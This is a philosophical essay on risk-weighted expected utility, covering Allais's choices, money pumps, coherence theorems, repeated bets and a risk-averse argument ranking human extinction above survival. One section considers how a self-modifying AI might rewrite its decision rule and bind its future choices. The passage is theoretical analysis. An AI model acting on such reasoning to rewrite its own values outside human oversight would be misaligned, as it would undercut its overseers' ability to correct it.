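Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised another difficulty, which Buchak discusses in her replies. A million dollars is a gamble over the different lives it might lead to, and replacing that gamble with its average utility can change the result under REU. They gave each sum a bell curve of possible utilities, with the curves centered on 0, 1 and 2. With a spread of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form pˣ produced Allais's choices. With a spread of 0.1, some did, but that spread implied near-certainty that a million dollars would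 make one's life better.

Buchak replies that lopsided curves restore the pattern, since a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely. She adds that people answering Allais's question take the sums at face value anyway. This second reply is enough to explain their choices, but it doesn't help someone who wants to apply the theory to galaxies, because the value of a galaxy also depends on what happens in it.

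### Redescribing the outcomes

Defenders of expected utility often reply that Allais's table describes the outcomes too coarsely. Getting nothing may be worse after turning down a sure million than after taking a long shot, because of the regret. If the regretful nothing has a utility below −9 and the other utilities stay at 0, 1 and 2, maximizing expected utility leads to both of Allais's choices. Schwarz objects even to calling this "redescribing", arguing that we shouldn't assume a list of material goods was the correct description in the first place.

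Pettigrew's version, in the post *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, doesn't rely on regret and covers every agent that follows Buchak's rule. It attaches utility to an outcome together with the option that produced it, so $5 million from the mixed lottery and $5 million for certain are different outcomes. REU is a sum of terms p·s·u, where p is an outcome's probability, u is its utility and s is a correction from the risk function. Buchak multiplies s by p to get a decision weight, while Pettigrew multiplies s by u to get a new utility. The total is the same either way, so the agent is maximizing expected utility, calculated with the new utilities.

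If each outcome belongs to only one option, though, we may be unable to infer anything from an agent's past choices about how it will value a new option's outcomes. Pettigrew prevents this by requiring that every new utility be derived from the utility of the same outcome received for certain, using one fixed risk function. He also argues that it can be reasonable to care how an outcome came about. For example, someone might think a prisoner's death is worse if they fired the shot themselves.

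In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak concedes that this construction is consistent but calls the new utility "a muddle" of two attitudes. Allais's mixed lottery illustrates her objection. With r(p) = p², the new utilities are 0 for nothing, 1.09 for $1 million and 0.2 for $5 million, so $5 million ranks below $1 million. Adding 1 to all the original utilities changes none of the agent's choices, but the new utilities become 1.99, 2.18 and 0.3, so $5 million now ranks below even getting nothing.

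Buchak seems right that these numbers no longer measure how much the agent wants each outcome. But the dispute matters little for predicting behavior, since the agent takes the same bets under either description. If agents like this count as expected utility maximizers, a proof that a superintelligence will maximize expected utility would be even less useful for predicting which risks it will take.

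### A risk-weighted view of human survival

Pettigrew later used Buchak's theory to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to make it a good one. Longtermists usually argue that preventing extinction has a higher expected value than other good causes. Pettigrew accepts their view of what is valuable and changes only the rule for handling risk.

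His model has four possible futures. One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy (10 billion people for a billion years) | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

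A donor can keep their money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation uses painless means to raise it by the same amount. The other three futures gain or lose probability in proportion.

A donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected utility, the most of any option. With the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, the order reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation best and the Happy Future Fund worst. This function is only moderately cautious, since under it Sheila would value an even chance of 100 new species or none as much as 35 for certain.

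The reversal comes from the weights that multiply the best and worst utilities in the REU sum.

| Risk function | Weight on the long happy future | Weight on the long miserable future |
|---|---|---|
| √p | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| p (expected utility) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| p^1.5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| p² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Expected utility gives the happy future 100 times the weight of the miserable one. A risk-averse agent with r(p) = p^1.5 instead gives the miserable future almost five times the weight of the happy one. It therefore values humanity's present prospects at about −10¹², which is worse than the 10⁴ it assigns to certain extinction. A risk-seeking agent with r(p) = √p gives the happy future about 60,000 times the weight of the miserable one.

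Pettigrew found that the result for p^1.5 holds whatever the starting probability of extinction, but it is more sensitive to other numbers. If art, science and the like made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, the Happy Future Fund would again be the better choice, although with p^1.6 even an eightfold increase wouldn't be enough. Pettigrew also assumes that the miserable future is 100 times less likely than the happy one. If it were 300 times less likely, an agent with p^1.5 would favor survival. Nobody knows these probabilities that precisely.

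Pettigrew expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the longtermist's values or consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters. He stays neutral himself and doesn't conclude that anyone should hasten extinction.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue that the practical advice wouldn't follow anyway. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from miserable futures to good ones than to extinction. Realistic routes to extinction, such as war, would also make misery more likely. These points count against the Quiet End Foundation as a policy, but an agent with Pettigrew's numbers would still prefer a painless end to our present prospects.

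Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also found that such an agent can be averse to gaining a useful power. Suppose civilizations on two planets will share the same fate, with a 70% chance of utopia (utility 100 per planet) and a 30% chance of dystopia (−100). With r(p) = p², letting civilization continue on one planet is worth −2, while its extinction is worth 0. Humanity could die out now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it end civilization on the other planet as well. Waiting might let the agent stop a gamble it considers unacceptable, but it scores −15.5, compared with −2 for dying out now. Waiting scores lower because the chance of ending both civilizations adds a middle outcome, worth 0, which takes more weight from the best case than from the worst.

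### Whose attitude to risk?

Pettigrew has a further argument, meant to apply even to donors who are neutral to risk. He imagines a climber leading a roped group of eight toward a dangerous stretch, with no time to consult them. Five would go on and three would rather turn back, and he thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when a choice could harm other people, we should combine their risk functions into one, giving extra weight to the cautious, and apply it to everyone's total welfare. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, this might favor the Quiet End Foundation whatever the donor's own attitude to risk.

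Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk. In his example, Afryea and Beom-seok both have Allais's preferences. One policy gives Afryea the sure million and Beom-seok the 10% chance of $5 million. The other gives Afryea the mixed lottery and Beom-seok the 11% chance of $1 million. Both people prefer the first policy. But whichever ticket comes up, the two policies pay out the same two sums to different people, so total welfare is the same under both, and the method ranks them equally.

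Mogensen argues that to respect what Afryea and Beom-seok want, we would have to calculate the REU of each person's own prospects and then combine the results. This is impossible for people who exist in only some of the outcomes, as most people in Pettigrew's four futures do, because their welfare is undefined in the others.

Pettigrew replied that we need to justify only our risk function to others, not each decision we make with it. Mogensen finds this unconvincing, since someone who chose the second policy would still have ignored what both people wanted. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that our choices can affect which attitudes to risk exist. They imagine a parent who could have a timid child with risky prospects now or a bold child with a secure life later. Whichever child is born, the parent will have chosen wrongly by that child's attitude to risk.

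These are good reasons not to adopt future generations' risk function. They don't apply to an agent that is itself risk-averse in utility, and with Pettigrew's numbers that agent would still rank extinction above survival.

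## The same choices made in stages: money pumps and an agent that can rewrite itself

Allais's choices cause problems for an agent that learns something partway through, though they look harmless when it makes each one in a single step. The agent in Buchak's example has the risk function r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Suppose it faces the first of Allais's choices in two stages. If the draw produces a ticket from 1 to 89, the agent gets $1 million and nothing more happens. If the draw produces one of the other 11 tickets, the agent learns only that the ticket is one of those 11, then chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

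Before the draw, the agent plans to take the sure million, which has a risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of 1. Planning to gamble amounts to taking the mixed lottery, which has an REU of only 0.9901. But if the agent learns that one of the last 11 tickets has come up, it values the gamble at about 1.65 and now prefers it.

### What the reversal costs

Before the draw, the agent would pay up to 0.0099 units of utility, the difference between the two plans, to have someone remove its later choice. Yet it could follow the same plan without paying, by choosing the sure million when the time came.

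Whether the agent pays depends on how it treats its own future choices. A naive agent follows the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will stick to it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best option given those predictions. A resolute agent chooses the plan it judges best at the outset and carries it out even where it would later prefer to deviate. Suppose it costs the agent 0.005 to bind itself.

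| Way of choosing | What the agent does | Value of the result, judged before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to play safe, doesn't pay, then gambles | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that it would gamble, so pays to bind itself | 0.995 |
| Resolute | Plans to play safe, doesn't pay, and plays safe | 1 |

A dealer can do worse things to the naive agent. Briggs (2014), in *Lecture 5*, describes a pump in which an agent called Rhoda first chooses between the sure million and the mixed lottery plus a small guaranteed bonus. She takes the sure million. If one of the last 11 tickets comes up, the dealer lets her switch to the gamble without the bonus, and she does. Whichever ticket it is, she ends up with what the mixed lottery would have given her, minus the bonus. (The bonus must be worth less than 0.0099. The one Briggs uses is worth 0.1 on this scale, and Rhoda would simply take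 it.)

We can use the same numbers to see why the agent might accept a loss to stay ignorant. Suppose it must choose between the sure million and the mixed lottery, and someone offers to tell it first whether the ticket is among the last 11. If it declines the offer, it takes the sure million, which scores 1. If it accepts, it foresees that it would gamble on hearing yes, so it faces the mixed lottery, which scores 0.9901. It would therefore sacrifice as much as 0.0099 of its score to avoid hearing the answer.

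Free information can never hurt an expected utility maximizer in this way. Learning the information first lets it pick the best option in each case, which gives it at least as much expected utility as choosing any single option for all cases.

In a second pump, Briggs adds a bonus for listening to the news. The agent refuses both the news and the bonus, although it could have listened, collected the bonus and then taken the sure million. Briggs says that both pumps require naive choice, but this seems right only for the first. In the second, the sophisticated agent turns down the bonus, while a naive agent would take it, expecting to choose the sure million afterwards.

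### Gustafsson's pump for independence

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson turns this pattern into an argument for the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a gamble that gives B with probability p and C otherwise to the same gamble with A in place of B. In the staged version of Allais's choice, A is the 10/11 chance of $5 million, B and C are both a sure $1 million, and p is 11%.

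1. The agent starts out with the mixture of B and C, which here is just the sure million.
2. A dealer offers to settle the matter for a small fee, say 0.005. If the agent pays, it gets B or C less the fee, and the dealer makes no more offers.
3. If the agent refuses, the draw takes place. With probability 1 − p it gets C. With probability p, the dealer offers to swap B for A.
4. The agent knows it would accept that swap, because it prefers A to B. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with the mixture of A and C, which scores 0.9901.
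5. Paying the fee scores 0.995, so the agent pays.

If it had refused both offers, it would have kept B or C in full. It is 0.005 worse off whichever ticket comes up.

The argument assumes that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, and that if it strictly prefers one option to another, it still does when the preferred option comes with a small enough fee. It also assumes what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls decision-tree separability, which means that an agent should judge its options at each point only by what it can still reach. Finally, the agent must expect to choose rationally later. Philosophers have criticized this kind of backward reasoning because it often requires an agent to trust its own rationality even after it has made a mistake. Gustafsson's pump avoids this problem because the reasoning leads the agent to pay at once, which ends the series, so the agent needs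 to trust itself only at points it could reach without a mistake.

An agent could have Allais's preferences without preferring the 10/11 gamble to a sure million, and this pump wouldn't work on it. Gustafsson describes another pump that would. A coin toss decides which of Allais's choices the agent will face. On heads it holds the 11% chance of $1 million, and on tails it holds the mixed lottery. Either way, the dealer will then offer, for a fee of 0.004, to swap what the agent holds for the option it prefers. On heads the agent would pay for the 10% chance of $5 million, and on tails it would pay for the sure million.

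Taken together, though, the swaps cost the agent 0.004 and leave its chances unchanged, at 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. The agent can see this before the toss, and will pay 0.002 to call off the later offers. Again, it could have kept what it had for free by refusing every offer. This pump needs the further assumption that attaching a fee to every outcome makes a prospect worse. Gustafsson points out that Buchak accepts a stronger principle.

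### Why foresight doesn't help

Looking ahead saves the professor from the dean's simplest trick, but it makes the risk-weighted agent pay. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show that this problem also arises outside Buchak's theory, for agents that care whether they know the odds.

Imagine a fair coin and an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on heads than on red, and on tails than on black. Suppose that before betting, it will learn whether the coin flip matches the ball drawn, where heads matches red and tails matches black. A bet on red is then the same as a bet on heads if they match, and the same as a bet on tails if they don't.

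Suppose the agent, on hearing that they don't match, would like tails at least as much as heads. Then it will like red at least as much as heads whatever it hears, although it prefers heads now. If it would instead like heads better than tails, the same thing happens with black and tails. So the agent can always foresee a reversal on one pair of bets. The dealer attaches a small penalty to the bet that the agent prefers now, which guarantees that it would switch after the news. The dealer then charges a little more to withhold the news, and a sophisticated agent pays to avoid hearing it.

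Only the first half of this argument concerns ambiguity. The second half applies to any agent that can foresee such a reversal, including Buchak's agent, which stops preferring the sure million once it learns whether the ticket is among the last 11.

The proof assumes very little about how the agent handles uncertainty, so a new theory is unlikely to avoid its conclusion. Elga and Gustafsson also give versions for naive agents and for myopic agents, which treat each choice as their last. Neither version works against a resolute agent. They acknowledge that inferring irrationality from a money pump would require showing that agents with more orthodox preferences are safe from pumps, and answering many objections to the inference itself.

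### Sticking to the plan

Buchak's own defense is that a sensible agent considers its choices together. Replying to James Joyce, she discusses Jacob, who has linear utility for money and r(p) = p². One bookie charges 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if an event with a 30% probability happens. Another will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. If Jacob judged each offer separately, he would pay at most 9 cents for the bet and want at least 51 cents to sell it. He would therefore refuse both offers and miss a guaranteed profit of 40 cents. Buchak answers that Jacob should recognize buying and then selling as the best plan and carry it out.

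This is a good answer for Jacob, but he doesn't need any resolve to follow it, because once he has bought the bet, he wants to sell it for 50 cents. The agent in the staged version of Allais's choice does need resolve, because the plan it made before the draw requires it to turn down a gamble it values at 1.65 and take a million it values at 1.

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent could manage this and rejects them all. In the most direct one, which he attributes to David Gauthier and to Buchak's book, the agent acts against its later preference. He considers this irrational because the plan served the agent's ends when the agent made it, but by the time of the later choice the agent would do better by its own standards to drop it.

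The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans, either because it has a separate preference for steadfastness or because it counts a million won by sticking to the plan as a different outcome from a million won otherwise. Gustafsson replies that any such preference belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences, and that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to value following it. A weaker policy is to stick to a plan only when the agent doesn't prefer to deviate, but that wouldn't help Buchak's agent, which does prefer to deviate here.

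The remaining two accounts matter most for a machine. In one, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, and in the other it makes deviating impossible. Gustafsson objects that both add an option that the original problem didn't contain. For Odysseus, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast is a different choice from sailing past them untied. If the added option is too expensive, the agent won't take it, and the money pump works as before. Gustafsson also argues that an agent that has to change its preferences to avoid losing money has conceded that something was wrong with them.

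The first objection is weak against an AI that can edit its own code, because such an agent really can bind itself to a plan, perhaps easily. The second is more serious, but it leaves open what the agent's new preferences would be.

### What the agent would turn itself into

A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent using it would not choose to replace it. The risk-weighted rule isn't stable for a sophisticated agent. If the agent would pay 0.005 to bind itself to one plan, it also has reason to change its code to bind itself to all its best plans. An expected utility maximizer, including one with a CARA curve, has no such reason, because its later choices agree with its plans.

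The agent might not turn itself into an expected utility maximizer, because it would use its current risk function to judge each possible successor by what that successor would do. The scores for the staged choice are as follows.

| Successor | What it does if one of the last 11 tickets comes up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, with no way to bind itself | Gambles | 0.9901 |
| Expected utility maximizer with utilities 0, 1 and 2 | Gambles | 0.9901 |
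| Expected utility maximizer with utilities 0, 1 and 1 | Plays safe | 1 |
| Agent that carries out the plan ranked best at the outset | Plays safe | 1 |

The agent would gain nothing by keeping its utilities and dropping its risk function. Doing so would remove the conflict between the plan and the later choice, but the resulting successor would follow the plan that the agent likes less. No successor can score higher than the one in the last row, because anything a successor does amounts to following some plan, and that one follows the best plan.

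The third row also matters, because the agent could get the same result by becoming an expected utility maximizer with a more cautious utility curve. We can see why by returning to the coin toss that decides which of Allais's choices the agent will face, this time without the dealer and the fees, and with the agent settling on a complete plan before the toss.

| Plan | Chance of at least $1 million | Chance of $5 million | REU |
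|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safer option in both choices | 55.5% | 0 | 0.3080 |
| Take the riskier option in both | 54.5% | 10% | 0.3070 |
| Choose as Allais's subjects do | 55% | 5% | 0.3050 |

An agent that plans far enough ahead takes the sure million in one case and the 11% chance of $1 million in the other, instead of making Allais's pair of choices. An expected utility maximizer would do the same if it valued $5 million less than 1.1 times as much as $1 million.

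The result holds for any smooth, convex risk function. Randomizing between plans never helps a risk-averse agent of this kind, so shifting a little probability from the best plan to any other can't raise its score. Calculating the effect of such a shift gives the utility curve v of an expected utility maximizer that would find the same plan best. At each level x of the original utility, the curve rises at the rate

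v′(x) = r′(P(x)),

where P(x) is the chance of ending up above x under the best plan. With r(p) = p², the rate is 2P(x), so each extra unit of utility counts in proportion to the chance of getting beyond it. That chance can only fall as x rises, which makes v concave in the original utility. The agent's caution therefore doesn't disappear when it becomes coherent. It moves from the risk function into the utility curve.

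So the two possible successors are more similar than they look, at least if the agent can commit itself, can foresee its choices and has enough computing power. To commit itself, the agent must also replace the standard it uses to judge further rewrites. If the successor still used the old risk function to decide whether to edit its code, it would edit the code again as soon as one of the last 11 tickets came up, and then gamble. The timing also matters, because an agent that gained the power to rewrite itself only after learning that one of those tickets had come up would commit itself to the gamble instead.

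Foresight matters because the curve v depends on the best plan, and the best plan depends on everything the agent expects to face. Someone may make an offer that the plan doesn't cover. A successor with a fixed utility curve could still choose, but it might not choose what the original agent would have planned. If the successor instead made a new plan with the old risk function whenever it was surprised, the reversals would return with each surprise. Buchak holds that an agent isn't irrational for missing a sure profit it couldn't have foreseen. That seems right, but an agent designing its successor would still want to reduce such losses.

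An expected utility maximizer can work through a decision tree one branch at a time. If it might face yes-or-no choices on 20 separate branches, it can settle them with 20 comparisons. A risk-weighted agent can't do this, because what it should do on one branch depends on what happens on the others. In the worst case, it would have to compare about a million (2²⁰) plans. This difference in computation favors a successor that maximizes expected utility with some rough approximation of v. If even the approximation used resources worth more than the losses it prevented, which are at most 0.0099 in the staged choice, the agent would do better to leave itself unchanged.

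### The dispute over coherence theorems

Buchak's agent would have a reason to become coherent if it could do so easily. Researchers have long disputed whether that holds for advanced AI in general, and much of the dispute is about completeness. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and for the full independence axiom both assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so those arguments fail for an agent with incomplete preferences.

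Elliott Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* therefore focuses on that axiom. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If the agent were indifferent between the two, it would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album.

An agent with such a gap could trade the egg plus a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't force it to make both trades. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this policy protects it from every pump for completeness without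 making it act against a preference. Buchak's agent can't defend itself this way, because it ranks all prospects by a single number and so has no gaps. Keeping to its plan does go against what it later prefers.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy and objects that an agent with no preference for its plan over the alternative wouldn't be irrational to deviate from the plan. That may be so, but a machine can follow the policy whether or not rationality requires it, so the objection doesn't help predict what a machine will do.

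One commenter on the post replied that the theorems are obviously real, that completeness seems reasonable, and that Thornley should describe a powerful and useful system that lacks it. The disagreement over the title is mostly about wording, since Thornley accepts the theorems and disputes only the conclusions people draw from them. The request for an example is fair, because we learn little from a system that is never offered a tempting trade.

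John Wentworth and a co-author make a stronger case in *Why Not Subagents?*, where they withdraw Wentworth's earlier claim that incomplete preferences can be harmless. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both agree. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap for pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

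They would do better to sign a contract under which each gives up one veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities carefully, they will end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. By the same reasoning, a single agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to rewrite itself to make them complete.

Thornley replied in the comments that the vetoes cause the trouble, not the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent could instead refuse any series of trades when another available series would be at least as good by all its standards and better by at least one. It would then accept anchovy as a step toward pepperoni without completing its preferences. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades will come up. Thornley answered that they can plan with probabilities, and that an agent unaware of a missed opportunity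 has no reason to change itself.

That last point seems hasty. An agent can know that it is likely to miss opportunities of a certain kind without knowing which ones, and could rewrite itself for that reason. Thornley conceded that such agents might be indifferent to completing their preferences, which is a problem for anyone who wants the gaps to last.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal rule of this type. The rule is meant to ensure that no one can force the agent into a sure loss, and that the agent never accepts one or passes up a sure gain by accident. A commenter on the paper suspected that the agent would in effect complete its preferences at the first step, when it picks a plan. If so, the rule would still protect the agent, but the gaps in its preferences would make little difference to its later behavior.

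### How strong the pressure is

An agent may not become coherent even when doing so would benefit it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions for such a change. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The likely losses must also be big enough to make fixing the inconsistency a priority, and the agent must treat them as a reason to change. The page concludes that there is some pressure toward coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

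AI Impacts also expects an agent that becomes coherent to behave much as it did before, but with fewer conflicts among its preferences. For example, if it used to trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve, and not develop an unrelated new desire. The cautious successors of Buchak's agent fit this expectation, but a risk-neutral successor would not.

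Bales gives further reasons for doubt. An agent loses nothing from pumps that nobody runs, and anyone who wanted to exploit an AI could use fraud or force instead, which work just as well on agents that satisfy every axiom. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive fierce competition. Making an AI fully coherent also uses effort that could improve it in other ways, and maximizing expected utility exactly takes too much computation if the AI models the world in much detail.

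He adds that an incoherent AI could have reasons not to build a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without the cycle would have to drop one of these preferences. If it dropped the preference for C over A, it might pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would consider a waste. Buchak's agent would have the same objection to a successor that kept its utilities but dropped its risk function, since that successor would pay for the gamble. Bales concludes that we should expect advanced AI to come closer to maximizing expected utility than it otherwise would, especially where exploitation is likely, but that we shouldn't expect an exact match.

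His point about money pumps that nobody runs is convincing for the professor with circular preferences, who loses money only if someone like the dean exploits them. It is weaker for an agent with a risk function, because information arrives in stages whether or not anyone is trying to exploit the agent. A sophisticated agent of this kind would sometimes avoid useful information, and a naive one would keep abandoning its plans. Both would have some reason to rewrite themselves even if nobody tried to exploit them. In the staged choice, the rewritten agent would still take the sure million.

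## A bet taken once and the same bet taken many times

The economist Paul Samuelson offered some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss. They could pick a side, win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it didn't. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but added, "I'll take you on if you promise to let me make 100 such bets." In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson called this reasoning a fallacy.

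The fallacy is appealing because the hundred bets pay $5,000 on average and lose money only if the colleague wins fewer than 34 tosses. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of a loss at 1 in 2,300 and quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that the package is "so attractive that no sane person would reject it." If the colleague was right, a superintelligence that makes billions of decisions might act as if it were risk-neutral, whatever its utility curve or risk function.

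### Samuelson's theorem

Samuelson proved that if an expected utility maximizer would refuse a bet at every level of wealth it could reach during a series of such bets, it must also refuse the series. For the colleague, those levels run from $9,900 below his starting wealth to $19,800 above it.

Let w be the agent's starting wealth and Wₖ its wealth after k independent bets. Whatever Wₙ₋₁ turns out to be, the agent would rather stop there than take one more bet, so the last bet lowers its expected utility. Averaging over all the possible values of Wₙ₋₁ gives

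E[u(Wₙ)] < E[u(Wₙ₋₁)].

The same reasoning applies to the bet before that, and so on back to the first. Therefore E[u(Wₙ)] < u(w), so the agent does better by refusing the whole series.

The proof is sound, but few plausible utility curves satisfy its premise. A logarithmic agent accepts the single bet once it has more than $200, and a square-root agent once it has more than $112.50. A CARA agent with α above about 0.0048 refuses the bet at every level of wealth, but it would also refuse to risk $145 on a coin toss, however large the prize. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series might be acceptable if the single toss became acceptable at higher levels of wealth. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) developed this point by showing that an expected utility maximizer can reject a bet on its own and still accept many of them.

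A CARA agent can't do this. Its certainty equivalent for a gamble X is −(1/α)·log E[e^(−αX)]. For independent bets, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations, so

CE(X₁ + … + Xₙ) = −(1/α)·log (E[e^(−αX)])ⁿ = n·CE(X).

If one bet is worth minus $5 to the agent, a hundred are worth minus $500.

Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with subdividing them. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss. If it also doubles the number of its owners, each owner's largest possible loss stays the same and becomes less likely. The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. The standard deviation of his winnings, a measure of their spread, would have been $15, compared with $150 for one full-sized bet and $1,500 for a hundred. Any expected utility maximizer with a smooth utility curve will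 accept a favorable bet if the stakes are small enough.

### The colleague as a risk-weighted agent

Stefánsson reduces Samuelson's result to two assumptions: transitivity and event-wise dominance, the principle that Ahmed criticized Buchak's theory for giving up. Event-wise dominance implies that if the colleague would rather not add the hundredth bet whatever the result of the first 99, he shouldn't add it in advance either. Stefánsson points out that taking all 100 bets turns out better than taking 99 whenever the hundredth bet wins, so there is a reason to prefer all 100. Anyone who thinks Allais's choices are reasonable already rejects event-wise dominance, and can reject Samuelson's conclusion too.

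An agent that follows Buchak's rule, with linear utility and the risk function r(p) = p², makes the same choices as the colleague. The REU of a gamble is then the average of the worse of two independent draws from it, because if one draw has probability p of reaching a given level, both draws reach it with probability p².

| Number of bets | REU of the series | REU per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25 | −$25 |
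| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $236 | $23.60 |
| 100 | $4,155 | $41.55 |

For a large number n of independent bets, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is approximately

REU ≈ nμ − 0.56σ√n.

The expected gain grows in proportion to n, while the deduction for risk grows only with the square root of n. The score per bet therefore approaches the expected value, which is $50 here.

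*Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma 2019) uses this success as an objection to Buchak's theory. The theory was supposed to justify ordinary caution about small risks, but nobody faces just one small risk. A commuter chooses every day between cycling, which always takes the same time, and a train that may be early or late. If these choices have the same utilities as Samuelson's bet, a resolute commuter who plans two days at a time will cycle, and one who plans three days at a time will take the train. Adding a risky lunch to the two-day plan also makes the commuter take the train.

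The agent therefore needs some way to decide how far ahead to plan. Thoma appeals to a common view among decision theorists that a simplified version of a problem is a good guide only if the agent would choose the same way with everything relevant included. For a resolute agent, everything relevant includes all the risky choices of its life. It should then treat small gambles almost as if it were maximizing expected value, and its risk function will have little visible effect on its behavior.

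A defender of Buchak could let agents plan over whatever period they like. Thoma replies that the theory would then permit almost any pattern of choices, and the risk function r(p) would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk. This would make an agent's behavior much harder to predict, because we would need to know which decisions it considers together as well as its r(p).

Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* applies similar reasoning to ethics. Suppose a city official can save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain, or take an even chance of saving all of them or none. Many people would choose the safe response. But if agencies around the world faced 100 such outbreaks, always taking the risk would have only a 2.8% chance of failing to save more people than always playing safe. Zhao argues that each official should follow the policy they would want for the whole series,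 whether that means one person's decisions over a lifetime or everyone's decisions together.

### One cure or a chance of 101

These arguments rely on the law of large numbers, under which the average result of many independent trials gets close to its expected value. The law doesn't cover expected utility or REU. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson tries to supply the missing proofs and finds many exceptions.

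In his main example, a donor has $50 to give to one of two charities. The first will certainly cure one person of blindness. The second has a 1% chance of persuading a government to improve sanitation, which would prevent 101 cases of blindness, and otherwise achieves nothing. Giving to the second charity prevents 1.01 cases on average.

Suppose the donor's utility is log(v + 1), where v is the number of cures. For a single donation, the sure cure has an expected utility of 0.69, against 0.05 for the gamble. If the donor makes the same choice 10,000 times, the gambles are slightly better, at 9.22 against 9.21. Wilkinson calculates that the gambles are better only with at least 5,060 repetitions. With square-root utility, the sure cures are better up to 2,540 repetitions.

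An REU agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility prefers the gambles only after about 321,000 repetitions, when their advantage of 0.01 per repetition overtakes the deduction for risk. Wilkinson mistakenly gives the figure as 11. Eleven gambles have an REU of about 1.1, which is more than that of one sure cure, but the alternative is eleven sure cures. Even at 10,000 repetitions, the gambles have an REU of about 9,530, compared with 10,000 for the sure cures. Wilkinson is right that the agent eventually switches, but a donor who gave $50 every day would take almost 900 years to reach that point.

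Wilkinson states four theorems. In each, all the gambles are independent and option L has a strictly higher expected value than option M. Wilkinson claims that the agent will then prefer L's side of the comparison whenever n is large enough.

| Theorem | What the agent compares | Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n copies of L with n copies of M | Expected utility | Utility increases with value, and the Arrow–Pratt coefficient strictly increases or strictly decreases |
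| 2 | n copies of L with n copies of M | REU | The risk function is continuous |
| 3 | L or M once, followed by the same n other gambles | Expected utility | As in theorem 1, and the variances of the other gambles are positive and bounded above |
| 4 | L or M once, followed by the same n other gambles | REU | As in theorem 2, and the variances of the other gambles are positive and bounded above |

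The last two matter because people rarely face exactly the same decision twice. If they hold, taking many different small gambles over a lifetime can have the same effect as repeating one gamble.

Theorem 1 is too broad as stated. An agent with the utility curve u(v) = −e^(−v) − e^(−2v) meets its conditions, because the agent's Arrow–Pratt coefficient falls steadily from 2 toward 1. Yet the agent prefers the sure cures however often the choice is repeated, because the coefficient never falls far enough. For square-root and logarithmic curves the coefficient falls toward zero, so those agents change their minds.

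Zhao's argument has a similar gap. He uses a result from economics that an agent will prefer a long enough series of favorable bets to nothing, unless its utility falls exponentially or faster as losses grow. He then infers that the agent will prefer a series with higher expected values to one with lower. But suppose an agent's utility is v for losses and 1 − e^(−v) for gains. Its utility falls only in proportion to its losses, so it accepts long series of favorable bets. It still prefers n sure cures to n gambles for every n, because its utility flattens quickly as gains grow and the sure cures bring it close to the maximum much sooner.

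### Where caution survives

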